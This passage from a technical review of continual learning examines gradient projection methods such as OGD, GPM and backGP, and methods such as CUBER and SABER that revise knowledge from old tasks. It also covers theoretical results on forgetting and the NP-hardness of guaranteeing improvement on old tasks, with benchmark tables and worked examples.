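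| First | 784 | 81 | 390 | 543 |
| Second | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Last | 100 | 41 | 84 | 88 |

The second layer was full after six tasks, so its weights could no longer change, and the network learned the last four tasks by changing only the other two layers. After ten tasks, GPM had blocked about 73% of the whole parameter space. OGD's 2,000 gradients would have blocked 2.2%, but would have protected far less of the network's behavior.

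The space fills more slowly when tasks have similar inputs. The first layer needed 81 new directions for the first task but only 31 for the tenth, because stored directions already covered much of the later inputs. Five less similar tasks, whose inputs included house numbers, clothing and photographs, used 78% of the space available in a larger network. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, a network cannot learn anything new once the space is full, so a network of fixed size can learn only a limited number of such tasks.

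### Early benchmark results

In 2019 Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on three sequences of five MNIST tasks. Two used permuted and rotated digits. The third, split MNIST, asked the network to tell two digits apart in each task, with a separate output layer for each pair. Averaging their final accuracies over the five tasks gives:

| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | Split digits |
|---|---|---|---|
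| No protection | 79.6% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| EWC | 80.6% | 83.5% | 94.8% |
| A-GEM | 89.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| OGD | 88.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Joint training | 91.1% | 93.1% | 99.1% |

OGD was clearly better than A-GEM only on split digits. Both methods could store 200 items, but OGD stores gradients and A-GEM stores images. A gradient of this network contains more than 100 times as many numbers as an image, so OGD used far more memory. All the methods did badly on tasks that differed greatly from each other, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

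Saha and colleagues' permuted-digit experiment shows more clearly how the two kinds of projection differ. The table gives final average accuracy and BWT after one or five epochs on each of the ten tasks:

| Method | One epoch | Five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| OGD | 85.2%, −0.06 | 82.6%, −0.14 |
| GEM | 88.7%, −0.07 | 83.4%, −0.15 |
| Replay | 90.6%, −0.05 | 87.2%, −0.11 |
| GPM | 91.7%, −0.03 | 93.9%, −0.03 |
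| Joint training | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Longer training made OGD forget more, as one would expect if the parameters moved farther from the points where OGD computed its gradients. GPM forgot no more after five epochs than after one. Its guarantee does not depend on how far the parameters move, so the extra training could improve learning on each task.

On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, GPM reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for replay, 64.0% for A-GEM and 79.6% for joint training. On miniImageNet, the accuracies were 60.4%, 58.9%, 57.2% and 69.5%, in the same order. GPM's BWT was 0.00 on both datasets, so on average, accuracy on old tasks neither fell nor rose after the network learned them. The gap of seven to nine points between GPM and joint training was therefore already there when the network finished learning each task.

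In these experiments, the network received a label identifying the task each test image came from. In a harder test, Saha and colleagues trained a network on the ten digits one at a time and then had it choose among all ten. GPM reached 70.7% accuracy, with a BWT of −0.26, while a method that generated and replayed old examples reached 81.8%. Saha and colleagues concluded that some replay is probably unavoidable in this setting.

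### Projecting only some of the steps

Projection also removes helpful movement, so a learner might do better to project only when tasks conflict. Singh and colleagues propose an optimizer that compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and finds the largest cosine, a measure of agreement from −1 to 1. The optimizer takes the plain gradient step if this cosine is above an upper threshold, skips the step if it is below a lower threshold, and projects the gradient otherwise.

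The largest cosine is a poor test for harm, because it can be high when only one old task agrees with the step and all the others conflict with it. Singh and colleagues argue that accepted steps are safe, but their argument treats the largest cosine as if it were the smallest. In the three-parameter example, the cosines are −0.41 for task 1 and 0.82 for task 2. With an acceptance threshold of 0.80, the lowest value in their search range, the optimizer would take the plain gradient and harm task 1.

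The experiments give little reason to prefer the method, even though Singh and colleagues report its best result from a range of thresholds. On three permuted-digit tasks, its average accuracy was 79.4%, below both OGD (80.1%) and training with no protection (80.3%). On split digits it beat OGD, 80.5% to 68.0%, but Singh and colleagues' version of OGD scored only 42.7% on the last task, which it had just learned. Farajtabar and colleagues' version averaged 98.8% on the same kind of sequence. This gap suggests a problem with the baseline, which makes the improvement over OGD hard to interpret.

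### New gradients point in sharp old directions

GPM leaves the minor input directions free, assuming that changes along them do little harm. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* reports that new-task updates tend to point in the directions where the old loss curves most sharply. The assumption would be reasonable if the updates pointed in random directions, because an old loss usually curves sharply in very few directions.

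The study measures this alignment by comparing the curvature along an update r with the average curvature over all directions:

α = n · rᵀHr / (tr(H)‖r‖²),

where n is the number of parameters, H is the Hessian of the old loss and tr(H) is the sum of its eigenvalues. A random update has an α of about 1. In the two-parameter model, every entry of the old task's Hessian is 1. An update along (1, 1) has α = 2, the highest possible value there, while (1, 0) has α = 1 and the harmless direction (1, −1) has α = 0.

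For an old task trained to a minimum, forgetting is then approximately

½ · α · ‖r‖² · tr(H)/n.

Without α, this expression gives the average forgetting that a random update of the same length would cause. Alignment multiplies this average by α.

Three kinds of image network were trained on one CIFAR-100 task and then on another. Computing every eigenvector of such a large Hessian is impractical, so the study used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the distribution of curvature from Hessian-vector products. Nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. This alignment multiplied forgetting by about a thousand and persisted over the first 80 steps of new-task training. It also appeared when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation.

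The proposed explanation comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions. For a given layer, let A be the product of the matrices before it and B the product of those after it. If X holds the old inputs, changing this layer's weights by D changes the old outputs by

BDAX.

The new task's gradient for the same layer is BᵀE(AX_new)ᵀ, where X_new holds the new inputs and E the errors in the new outputs. Both expressions contain A and B. Training on the old task with a penalty on large weights leaves these products close to low rank, so they strongly amplify a few directions and nearly erase the rest. The new gradient therefore lies mostly in the directions that A and B amplify, and the old outputs are most sensitive to changes in those directions.

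A single-layer network has no A or B, and the effect disappears. For networks with two or more layers, the study proves an approximate lower limit on α. When the weight matrices are square, this limit is the number of layers times the number of inputs, divided by twice an effective rank. Four layers, 784 inputs and an effective rank of 10 give a limit of about 157. The proof covers only the first step of new-task training and assumes that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. Alignment also appears in measurements of nonlinear networks, but how it arises there remains an open question.

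The formula BDAX also explains why projection on inputs only partly solves the problem. If DAX were exactly zero, B would not matter, as the argument for a linear layer showed. GPM makes DAX small but not zero, because it ignores minor input directions, and B can amplify what remains. In the study's measurements, a projection method similar to GPM reduced α from about 1,000 to about 100, still far more alignment than a random update would have.

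The study's remedy, backGP, adds a second projection on the other side of D. It collects the gradients of the old loss with respect to each layer's outputs, and removes the part of the update that lies along their main directions. The table gives final accuracy and BWT, both in percentage points, for GPM on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image network. Spectral regularization is a separate addition that improves learning by keeping the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular:

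| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 76.8, −10.0 | 70.0, −18.1 | 59.7, −13.7 |
| GPM with spectral regularization | 80.2, −9.0 | 77.6, −14.9 | 63.5, −13.6 |
| GPM with spectral regularization and backGP | 86.3, −0.9 | 89.8, −0.4 | 72.7, −0.1 |

Across these benchmarks and three projection methods, the two additions together raised accuracy by an average of 12.7 points and reduced forgetting by 10.8. Adding backGP to projection methods that already had spectral regularization raised accuracy by 5.9 points and reduced forgetting by 8.1.

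The extra constraint also made new tasks harder to learn. With GPM, accuracy just after learning a task fell by about two points on CIFAR-100 and four on TinyImageNet, but the reduction in forgetting outweighed this loss.

GPM lost ten points of accuracy to forgetting in the first column, whereas Saha and colleagues, using a different network, reported no forgetting on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Accuracy just after learning each task averaged 86.8% in the newer experiment and about 72.5% in the older one, so GPM may have forgotten less in the older experiment partly because the network had learned less and had less accuracy to lose.

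### Linear regression with and without a shared solution

In linear regression, projection has an exact guarantee for the new task as well as the old ones. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) study tasks in which a parameter vector w must fit examples X_t with targets y_t, with loss ‖X_t w − y_t‖². They assume that each task has many solutions, which form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and that at least one w solves every task.

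After the first t − 1 tasks, let the columns of K be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions in which w can move without changing any old prediction. OGD's update is then

w ← w − ηKKᵀh,

where h is the new task's gradient. Starting from a solution to the old tasks, w never leaves the set of old solutions. Peng and colleagues prove that it converges to a point in that set where the new loss is as low as possible. If a shared solution exists, the lowest possible loss is also the lowest for the new task on its own, so the learner solves every task and forgets nothing. They show that GPM and several related methods do approximately the same thing in this setting.

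In the two-parameter model, for example, the old task requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and the new one requires θ₁ = 0. Starting from (1, 1), projected gradient descent moves the parameters along the line of old-task solutions to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

But suppose the new task has a target of 1.6 on the old input, (1, 1). Its solutions form the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.6, which is parallel to the old one, so no solution fits both tasks. The new gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so projection reduces it to zero and the learner stays at the old solution. The new loss remains at 0.08 however long training lasts. Peng and colleagues describe a learner in this position as "obsessed with the past". Joint training would reach a prediction of 1.8, with a loss of 0.02 on each task.

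The assumption of a shared solution also determines whether the ban on improving old tasks matters. If the learner has already solved the old tasks perfectly, their losses cannot fall further and the ban does no harm. The ban becomes harmful when an old task is only partly learned, so later methods relax the projection. In practice, it may be unclear whether a shared solution exists, and for more general solution sets, even checking this is NP-hard.

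Peng and colleagues also argue that a learner must retain information equivalent to the entire set of old solutions to avoid forgetting, no matter which task comes next. If it discards some solutions, those may be the only ones that also solve the next task. In linear regression, one solution and the matrix K are enough, and K shrinks as tasks accumulate. GPM stores the blocked directions instead, so its memory grows as the free space shrinks.

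### Random task order without protection

When the tasks have a shared solution, a learner with no memory of old tasks can also approach it by alternating between tasks, though more slowly. In the two-parameter example, a learner that has solved the old task at (1, 1) and then trains fully on the new one ends at (0, 1), where the old loss is 0.5. Retraining on the old task moves it to (0.5, 1.5), and retraining on the new one moves it to (0, 1.5), where the old loss is 0.125. Each further round cuts the old loss, measured after training on the new task, by a factor of four. The parameters approach (0, 2), which OGD would have reached the first time it trained on the new task.

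Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove a general version of this for tasks in random order. They assume that each task is an independent draw from a fixed distribution and that some parameter vector θ* solves every task. The learner fully fits each task by moving to the nearest of its solutions. In linear regression, gradient descent reaches that same point if it trains to convergence. Forgetting after k tasks is the average, over all of them, of half the squared distance from the current parameters to each task's set of solutions. If θ₁ is the starting point, expected forgetting in linear regression is at most

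10‖θ₁ − θ*‖²/k.

The proof treats each task as one step of stochastic gradient descent, so k counts tasks, not the gradient steps within each one. An earlier bound fell only as 1/k^{1/4}. Dereziński and Dong had already obtained a 1/k rate in 2026 by a different argument.

Moving to the nearest solution never takes the parameters farther from θ*, so forgetting cannot exceed half of ‖θ₁ − θ*‖². The new bound improves on this limit only after more than 20 tasks. For general convex solution sets, such as those in some forms of linear classification, the bound has a larger constant and an extra logarithmic factor, so it improves on the limit only after about 34,000 tasks.

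The result depends on the random order. When tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution, ones similar to earlier tasks keep returning and correct some of the damage, much as replay would. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier proof that memoryless training can cause catastrophic forgetting in the worst case, even for linear regression with a shared solution. Exact projection prevents forgetting in that setting, whatever the task order.

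## CUBER and SABER: changing old knowledge only where tasks agree

GPM blocks updates along the main input directions of every old task, including updates that would have helped. CUBER and SABER look for old tasks that a new task might improve, then change what the model learned on those tasks and protect the rest. Neither method stores old examples.

### How CUBER sorts old tasks

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, built CUBER on GPM's stored input directions. Before training on a new task t, CUBER computes the new task's gradient g_t and applies two tests to each old task j, separately in every layer. The first measures how much of g_t lies in S_j, the space spanned by task j's stored input directions:

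‖Proj_{S_j}(g_t)‖ ≥ ε₁‖g_t‖.

The second measures whether the two tasks push the weights the same way:

⟨g_j, g_t⟩ ≥ ε₂‖g_j‖‖g_t‖,

where g_j is the gradient that CUBER stored at the end of training on task j. The results determine how CUBER trains that layer:

| Projection onto S_j | Correlation with g_j | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Remove the part of the update in S_j, as GPM does |
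| Large | Low | Remove it, but learn a rescaled version of the old weights for use on the new task |
| Large | High enough | Keep it, with a penalty on movement in S_j, and also learn the rescaled version |

The rescaling comes from an earlier method, TRGP, and helps the new task without changing the old one. Only the last treatment can improve an old task to first order. There, CUBER minimizes

L_t(W) + λ‖Proj_{S_j}(W − W_{t−1})‖,

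where W_{t−1} is the layer's weight matrix before training on the new task. It repeats the correlation test at every step and returns to projection if the test fails. The experiments used ε₁ = 0.5, λ = 1 and ε₂ = 0, so any positive inner product passed the second test.

CUBER stores g_j, so it needs no old data, but the stored gradient can go out of date. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the old loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the new loss is ½(θ − 3)². Training on the old task stopped early, at θ = 0, where the old gradient is −1 and the new one is −3. Moving θ toward 3 first lowers the old loss from 0.5 to zero at θ = 1, then raises it to 2 at θ = 3. CUBER's repeated test does not detect that the old loss starts rising at θ = 1, because it still compares the new gradient with the stored value of −1. The penalty stops training at θ = 2, where the old loss is back at 0.5. GEM recomputes the old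 gradient, so with small steps it would stop near θ = 1.

### What the theorem requires

Lin and colleagues prove that k steps of plain gradient descent on the new task cannot leave the old loss above its starting value if the correlation test holds at every step and the step size is at most

2ε₂‖g_j‖/(βBk^{1.5}).

Here β is the smoothness constant of each loss and B is the maximum gradient norm. The proof applies the smoothness bound to the whole run. Correlation guarantees a first-order gain, and the step-size limit keeps any increase in loss from curvature smaller than that gain.

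The same argument works under the looser condition that the total length of the path is at most 2ε₂‖g_j‖/β. In the one-parameter example, β and ‖g_j‖ are both 1 and the correlation is perfect, so the longest safe path has length 2. It ends at θ = 2, where the old loss returns to its starting value.

Both conditions become stricter as the old gradient shrinks, so they leave almost no room for guaranteed improvement on a fully trained task. They also depend on ε₂, which the experiments set to zero, and at that value the theorem allows only a step size of zero. The theorem therefore motivates CUBER's design but does not cover the reported runs.

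A second theorem states that, for convex losses and sufficiently correlated gradients, training on the new task alone converges to the best parameters for both tasks together, but its proof shows only that the joint loss falls at each step. In the example, the joint loss is lowest at θ = 2, but the theorem's limit on the step size would keep θ below 0.5.

### Gains of a few tenths of a point

Lin and colleagues compared CUBER with seven other sequential methods. The table gives backward transfer in percentage points, with the spread over five runs for CUBER. OWM is an earlier projection method, and HAT protects old tasks with learned masks:

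| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five different datasets | Permuted digits, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWM | −30 | not given | not given | −1 |
| EWC | −2 | −12 | −4 | −4 |
| HAT | 0 | −3 | −1 | not given |
| A-GEM | −15 | −12 | −12 | −14 |
| Replay | −6 | −7 | −4 | −11 |
| GPM | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1 | −3 |
| TRGP | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.04 | −0.8 |
| CUBER | +0.13 ± 0.08 | +0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.00 |

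The two positive averages are larger than the spread between runs, so they are probably not due to chance, but they amount to one or two more correct answers per thousand test images. A separate comparison of thresholds gives +0.22 for CIFAR-100 at the same setting and final accuracy, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Raising ε₂ to 0.2, which would make a positive step size possible under the theorem, reduced the gain to 0.03.

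CUBER helps mainly by reducing forgetting. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for TRGP, but this was still about four points below joint training. Better backward transfer accounts for about 0.9 points of CUBER's 1.1-point lead over TRGP. Only about 0.1 points of that comes from old tasks rising above their earlier accuracy, and the rest comes from less forgetting.

Gains were still small when tasks overlapped. Lin and colleagues divided 50 CIFAR-100 classes into seven tasks, some of which shared half their classes with the previous task. Average backward transfer was +0.28 points for CUBER and −0.18 for TRGP, but they didn't report the spread. The largest gain on an old task from learning a single new one was 0.71 points, while the gain for another pair with five classes in common was only 0.03. When tasks share classes, training on the new task is also further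 training on part of the old one, so even these gains aren't purely transfer between different tasks.

Unfinished training probably played little part in the CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet results, because training on each task lasted up to 200 or 100 epochs, with early stopping on validation loss. On three of the benchmarks, CUBER took 1.55 to 1.86 times as long as GPM, and it also stores a pruned gradient for each old task.

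### SABER: revising earlier prompts

*Turning Back Without Forgetting* (Tiwari and Ji, 2026) introduces SABER for language models that learn each task through a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before the input, while the model's weights stay frozen. Freezing each prompt after training protects the old task but prevents later tasks from improving it. SABER revises selected old prompts during the last two epochs of training on each new task.

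SABER has two ways of selecting old prompts. One of them, SABER-P, uses gradients. After training on task i, it collects the gradients of that task's prompt over many batches and stores their three main directions, U_i, along with the average gradient. When task t arrives, it computes g_{t→i}, the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to the old prompt. It selects the old prompt if the projection of this gradient onto the space spanned by U_i has, on average, at least a tenth of the gradient's length, and if the average old and new gradients have a positive inner product.

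SABER-L measures the Wasserstein distance between the two tasks' batch losses, which is the average amount by which one set of losses must shift to match the other. It measures this distance without a prompt and then with the old task's prompt applied to both tasks, and selects the prompt if the distance falls by at least 0.2. For example, if the losses are 2 on the old task and 3 on the new one without the prompt, and 0.5 and 1 with it, the distance falls from 1 to 0.5, so SABER-L selects the prompt.

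The loss test can accept a prompt that doesn't help the new task. If a prompt lowers the old loss from 3 to 1 and leaves the new loss at 1, the distance falls from 2 to 0, a much larger reduction than in the first case.

Once SABER has selected a prompt u_i, it applies the update

u_i ← u_i − η(I − ŨŨᵀ)g_{t→i}.

At first Ũ is the same as U_i. SABER then adds each direction it has used, so later revisions cannot undo earlier ones.

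This projection discards the agreement that SABER-P's test checks for. Suppose the old gradient is (0, 1, 0), U_i contains only that direction, and the new gradient is (−1, 2, 1). The two gradients have an inner product of 2, and moving along the second entry would help both tasks. CUBER would keep that entry, but SABER removes it and uses (−1, 0, 1), whose inner product with the old gradient is zero.

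To first order, then, SABER can improve the old task only through weaker gradient directions that U_i leaves out. There are many of these, since a T5-Large prompt has 10,240 numbers and U_i covers three directions. Tiwari and Ji prove that, with small enough steps, revision cannot raise the new task's loss as measured with the old prompt. They do not prove that the old task's own loss falls or even stays the same.

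### SABER's gains and costs

Tiwari and Ji used two sequences of 15 language tasks, each in two orders, with about 1,000 training examples per task. Long Sequence consists of classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. SuperNI also includes dialogue, question answering and summarization, most of which it scores by overlap with a reference text instead of accuracy. The table gives backward transfer in points, averaged over three runs, for a version of SABER that keeps a pool of separate prompts. Each cell gives the two task orders:

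| Model | Long Sequence, SABER-P | Long Sequence, SABER-L | SuperNI, SABER-P | SuperNI, SABER-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 1.76, 2.15 | 2.13, 3.12 | 1.86, 2.32 | 1.90, 2.88 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.56, 1.95 | 1.12, 2.11 | 2.13, 1.98 | 1.90, 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.14, 1.96 | not given | not given | not given |

Every baseline had negative backward transfer, with the best at −0.1 to −0.3 points. Most of SABER's gains were several times the spread between runs. The exceptions were LLaMA's gain of 0.12 on SuperNI, with a spread of 0.19, and T5-Large's gain of 2.13 on Long Sequence, with a spread of 1.18. SABER-P's average final score was 1.6 to 3.5 points above the best baseline. A second version, which adds a prompt shared by all tasks, had backward transfer of 0.9 to 2.8 points but did not always have the best final score.

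These gains are much larger than CUBER's, but other results from the same study make them harder to interpret. When Tiwari and Ji revised the Yelp prompt without any projection while training on Amazon reviews, accuracy on Yelp fell by 12.1 points in one comparison and rose by 0.5 in another. For IMDb and Amazon reviews, the changes were −4.4 and +1.0 points. They do not explain these differences, which are larger than SABER's average gain.

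Removing prompt selection from SABER did more damage than removing the projection of updates in all four combinations of model and benchmark tested. On Long Sequence with T5-Large, backward transfer was +1.95 points with both parts, −0.75 with selection alone and −1.78 with projection alone. Updates in directions that Tiwari and Ji describe as non-interfering can therefore harm an old task when the new one is a poor match.

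SABER increased total training time by 34% to 45%. On one A100 GPU, training on 15 tasks took 24 to 26 hours instead of 18 for T5-Large, and 100 to 105 hours instead of 73 for LLaMA-2-7B. After 15 tasks, the information SABER-P stores to compare tasks takes up only 2.4 megabytes.

### Can only similar tasks benefit?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, state as a theorem that only highly similar or positively correlated tasks can improve one another. They credit the result to earlier papers, including the CUBER paper by Lin and colleagues. But Lin and colleagues proved only that correlation can be enough to keep an old loss from rising when steps are small, not that it is necessary.

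Wang and colleagues also give a bound of their own. After the model learns task t, its error on old task i is at most

(error on task t) + (difference between the two tasks' inputs) + (difference between their correct labels).

They conclude that harmful transfer disappears if and only if the last two terms are zero, which does not follow from an upper bound. If both terms are zero and the new task's error is 10%, the bound still allows the old error to rise from 5% to 10%. If the terms are large, the bound barely restricts the old error, which may still fall.

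Whether the claim is true depends on what "similar" means. If it means a positive gradient inner product, the claim is almost true by definition for a single small step. But the sign of the inner product depends on the current parameters as well as the tasks. In the one-parameter example, no value of θ solves both tasks, yet training on the new task from θ = 0 initially helps the old one. Training on the new task from θ = 1, where the old task is fully learned, immediately harms the old task.

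If "similar" means related in content, the experiments contain small counterexamples. Wang and colleagues class the CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet sequences as dissimilar because their tasks share no classes, but CUBER's two positive results in the main comparison came from these sequences. Tiwari and Ji list paraphrase detection (QQP) and reading comprehension (MultiRC) as unrelated, but revising the QQP prompt during training on MultiRC raised QQP accuracy by 0.8 points. They give no spread for this result.

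The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that measured agreement between gradients predicts improvement. Tiwari and Ji report results for eight pairs of tasks. The five with projection scores above SABER-P's threshold of 0.1 gained between 0.06 and 1.92 points, and the three below it lost between 0.21 and 0.47 points. Eight selected pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Wang and colleagues' own method, ETCL, gives each task a sparse part of the network and freezes those weights after training. It improves old tasks only through the final classification layer, where it draws the weights of similar tasks together and uses GPM to limit forgetting. It counts two tasks as similar if the relative distance between their internal representations is smaller in the trained network than in an untrained one. As printed, the formula for relative distance divides the distance to each old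 task by the sum of distances to all old tasks. With only one old task, the result is always 1 for both networks, so the second task can never count as similar to the first.

The clearest test used sequences of closely related tasks. Each F-EMNIST task involves recognizing one person's handwriting, and each F-CelebA task involves deciding whether one celebrity is smiling. Backward transfer, in points, was:

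| Method | F-EMNIST, 10 tasks | F-EMNIST, 35 tasks | F-CelebA, 10 tasks | F-CelebA, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 2.18 | −0.07 | 1.04 | −0.46 |
| TRGP | 3.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CUBER | 2.15 | −1.26 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| ETCL | 1.41 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

ETCL was the only one of the four methods with a gain on every sequence, but its average gain of 1.06 points was barely above TRGP's 1.00, and the comparison doesn't report the spread between runs. GPM gained 2.18 points on the first sequence although it isn't designed to improve old tasks. Positive backward transfer alone therefore doesn't show that a method's mechanism for producing it works.

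ETCL had a much larger advantage in learning new tasks. On these four sequences, knowledge from old tasks raised accuracy on new ones by an average of 10.6 points over learning without it. On the five sequences that Wang and colleagues class as dissimilar, ETCL's backward transfer was zero. This result agrees with their claim but cannot prove it, because ETCL is designed to leave dissimilar old tasks alone.

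### Old tasks that still had something to learn

Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on six tasks from neuroscience. In one experiment, they deliberately switched tasks before the network had mastered them. Each task is a sequence of phases. In one task, the network waits, receives a stimulus with a direction, and then responds in that direction. Another task has the same first two phases but requires a response in the opposite direction. Their system infers the current phase and uses a separate set of weights for each phase, so tasks that share a phase also share its weights.

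Shan and colleagues normally trained on 256,000 trials per task, but used only 2,560 for this experiment. The loss on the first task kept falling during training on the second if the two tasks shared phases. They show this for three random seeds in each task order. An ordinary recurrent network with orthogonal projection showed no such improvement with either 2,560 or 3,840 trials per task.

Shan and colleagues report these results as loss curves, so the gain in accuracy points is unknown. The two networks also had different architectures, so projection may not be the only reason for the difference. All six tasks have different response phases, and they share only phases in which the network waits, receives a stimulus or holds it in memory. Further training on these shared phases can lower the old task's loss without making any more responses correct, though it may help indirectly by changing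 the network's state when the response begins. The old task's improvement is transfer, because it came from another task's data, but that data also continued the unfinished training on the shared phases.

Wong, Koh and Dobbie return to using old data in *Learning After Learning* (2024). Their method, LEAF, stores the full data of one chosen old task and retrains that task's part of the network when later learning has shifted the gradients enough. The retraining therefore depends on a large change rather than on the agreement CUBER requires. Any gain could come from the later tasks or simply from training on the old data a second time.

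The shared-solution result from Peng and colleagues implies that gains on old tasks are worth seeking only if the learner solved those tasks suboptimally. Two results fit this argument: CUBER makes only tiny gains on thoroughly trained tasks, and GEM's backward transfer falls from positive to negative when training increases from one epoch per task to five.

But Peng and colleagues' result concerns training loss, and a model can fit its training data perfectly and still make errors on new examples. The earlier two-parameter model at (1, 1) fits its only old example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2. Suppose the true rule behind both tasks is (0, 2). For a new old-task input of (1, 2), the model predicts 3 instead of 4. Learning the new task with orthogonal projection moves the parameters to (0, 2), which corrects this prediction while the old training loss stays at zero. The old task had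 too little data to determine the rule, and the new task's data supplied the missing information.

This may also be how GPM and SABER can improve old tasks while blocking updates along those tasks' main directions. Such gains are possible when tasks are related and have little data. On the ten-task F-CelebA sequence, separate networks averaged 75.6% accuracy and ETCL reached 87.3%, though mostly by learning new tasks better. To distinguish this kind of transfer from unfinished training, researchers could continue training on the old task alone for the same number of steps and compare the gains. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Tiwari and Ji report such a comparison.

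## Why guaranteed improvement on old tasks is computationally hard

CUBER and SABER raised accuracy on some old tasks, but neither method can guarantee a gain in advance. The difference between "do not worsen" and "improve" for a single step also applies to a whole training run. Let θ₀ be the current parameters. To ensure that no old loss rises, a learner needs parameters θ with

L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ₀) for every old task k,

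and θ₀ itself always qualifies. To make every old loss fall by some δ greater than zero, it needs

L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ₀) − δ for every old task k.

The current parameters never satisfy this condition, and sometimes no parameters do. A learner that guarantees improvement must therefore determine whether suitable parameters exist and find them if they do. It can do this quickly for a single small step, but over a whole training run the problem is NP-hard for neural networks. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of the input's length). Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

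### When one step can improve every old task

A small enough step along d lowers every old loss if ⟨g_k, d⟩ > 0 for every old task k. By Gordan's theorem, such a direction exists exactly when the old gradients cannot cancel, meaning that no sum Σ λ_k g_k equals zero when the weights λ_k are nonnegative and not all zero.

When the weighted gradients cancel, no direction improves every task. If Σ λ_k g_k = 0, then Σ λ_k⟨g_k, d⟩ = 0 for every direction d, but this sum would be positive if d improved every task.

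For the converse, take a model with two parameters and suppose that the gradients cannot cancel. No gradient is zero, because a zero gradient would count as a canceling sum by itself. Each gradient therefore has a direction, which can be marked as a point on a circle. Now look at the gaps between neighboring points:

- If one gap is larger than 180°, all the points lie on an arc shorter than 180°. The direction through the middle of that arc is less than 90° from every gradient, so its inner product with each of them is positive.
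- If the largest gap is exactly 180°, the gradients on either side of it point in opposite directions, and positive multiples of them cancel.
- If every gap is smaller than 180°, consider the direction −g_1. If another gradient points that way, it cancels g_1. Otherwise −g_1 lies between two neighbors less than 180° apart, so it is a sum of positive multiples of them, and adding g_1 to that sum gives zero.

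Since the gradients cannot cancel, only the case with a gap larger than 180° is possible, and there a common improvement exists.

With more parameters, an algorithm can find the direction by computing the shortest vector p among all weighted averages of the old gradients. If p is zero, the gradients cancel. Otherwise ⟨g_k, p⟩ is at least ‖p‖² for every task, because if it were smaller for some task, shifting a little weight to that task's gradient would make p shorter. Finding p is a quadratic program with one variable per old task, like GEM's dual problem. If every old loss is β-smooth, subtracting p/β from the parameters lowers each loss by at least ‖p‖²/(2β).

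In the three-parameter example with old gradients (1, 0, 0) and (−3, −1, 0), GEM returned (0, 0, 1), which improved neither old task. The shortest weighted average of the old gradients, (1, −4, 0)/17, would improve both but harm the new task, whose gradient is (−1, 2, 1). The direction d = (0.05, −0.2, 1) improves all three tasks. It lowers each old loss at a rate of 0.05 and the new loss at a rate of 0.55, compared with 1 under GEM, so a slight improvement on the old tasks reduces progress on the new one by almost half.

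In a network with millions of parameters and a few dozen old tasks, exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence. The main exception is at the end of training. An old task's gradient is zero at a minimum of its own loss, and the old tasks' gradients add up to zero at a minimum of their summed loss, which is the target of joint training. Close to either kind of minimum, p is very short and the guaranteed gain is tiny.

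### Improvement over a whole training run

A learner could keep taking steps along p until the old tasks' gradients canceled. These steps would not determine whether parameters far away were better for every old task, and a guarantee with a fixed δ requires determining this.

This question is hard even with one old task. Suppose a procedure could take any network and any δ, and either return parameters that lower the loss by at least δ or correctly report that none exist. To find out whether a network can reach a loss of τ, one could start from any parameters with a higher loss L and run the procedure once with δ = L − τ. Guaranteed improvement is therefore at least as hard as training the network optimally, even for a learner that has kept all of the old task's data.

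Optimal training is NP-hard even for small networks. The first results were for units with a step activation, which output either 0 or 1. Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete for a network with two such hidden units and one output, as *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Modern networks more often use ReLUs, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is NP-hard even when each input is only two numbers.

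Their result allows the number of hidden units to grow. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of fixed size with one hidden layer and one output. But the exponent in its running time depends on the network's size, so the algorithm is little help with a large model.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimizing the error of a network of two ReLUs is NP-hard even in the realizable case, where some choice of weights fits the data exactly.

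These worst-case results show that no fast algorithm can succeed on every data set unless P equals NP, but gradient descent often reaches a low loss on the data sets people use. The results also apply to joint training, so they do not show that learning tasks in sequence is harder than learning them together.

### Acceptable parameters for each task

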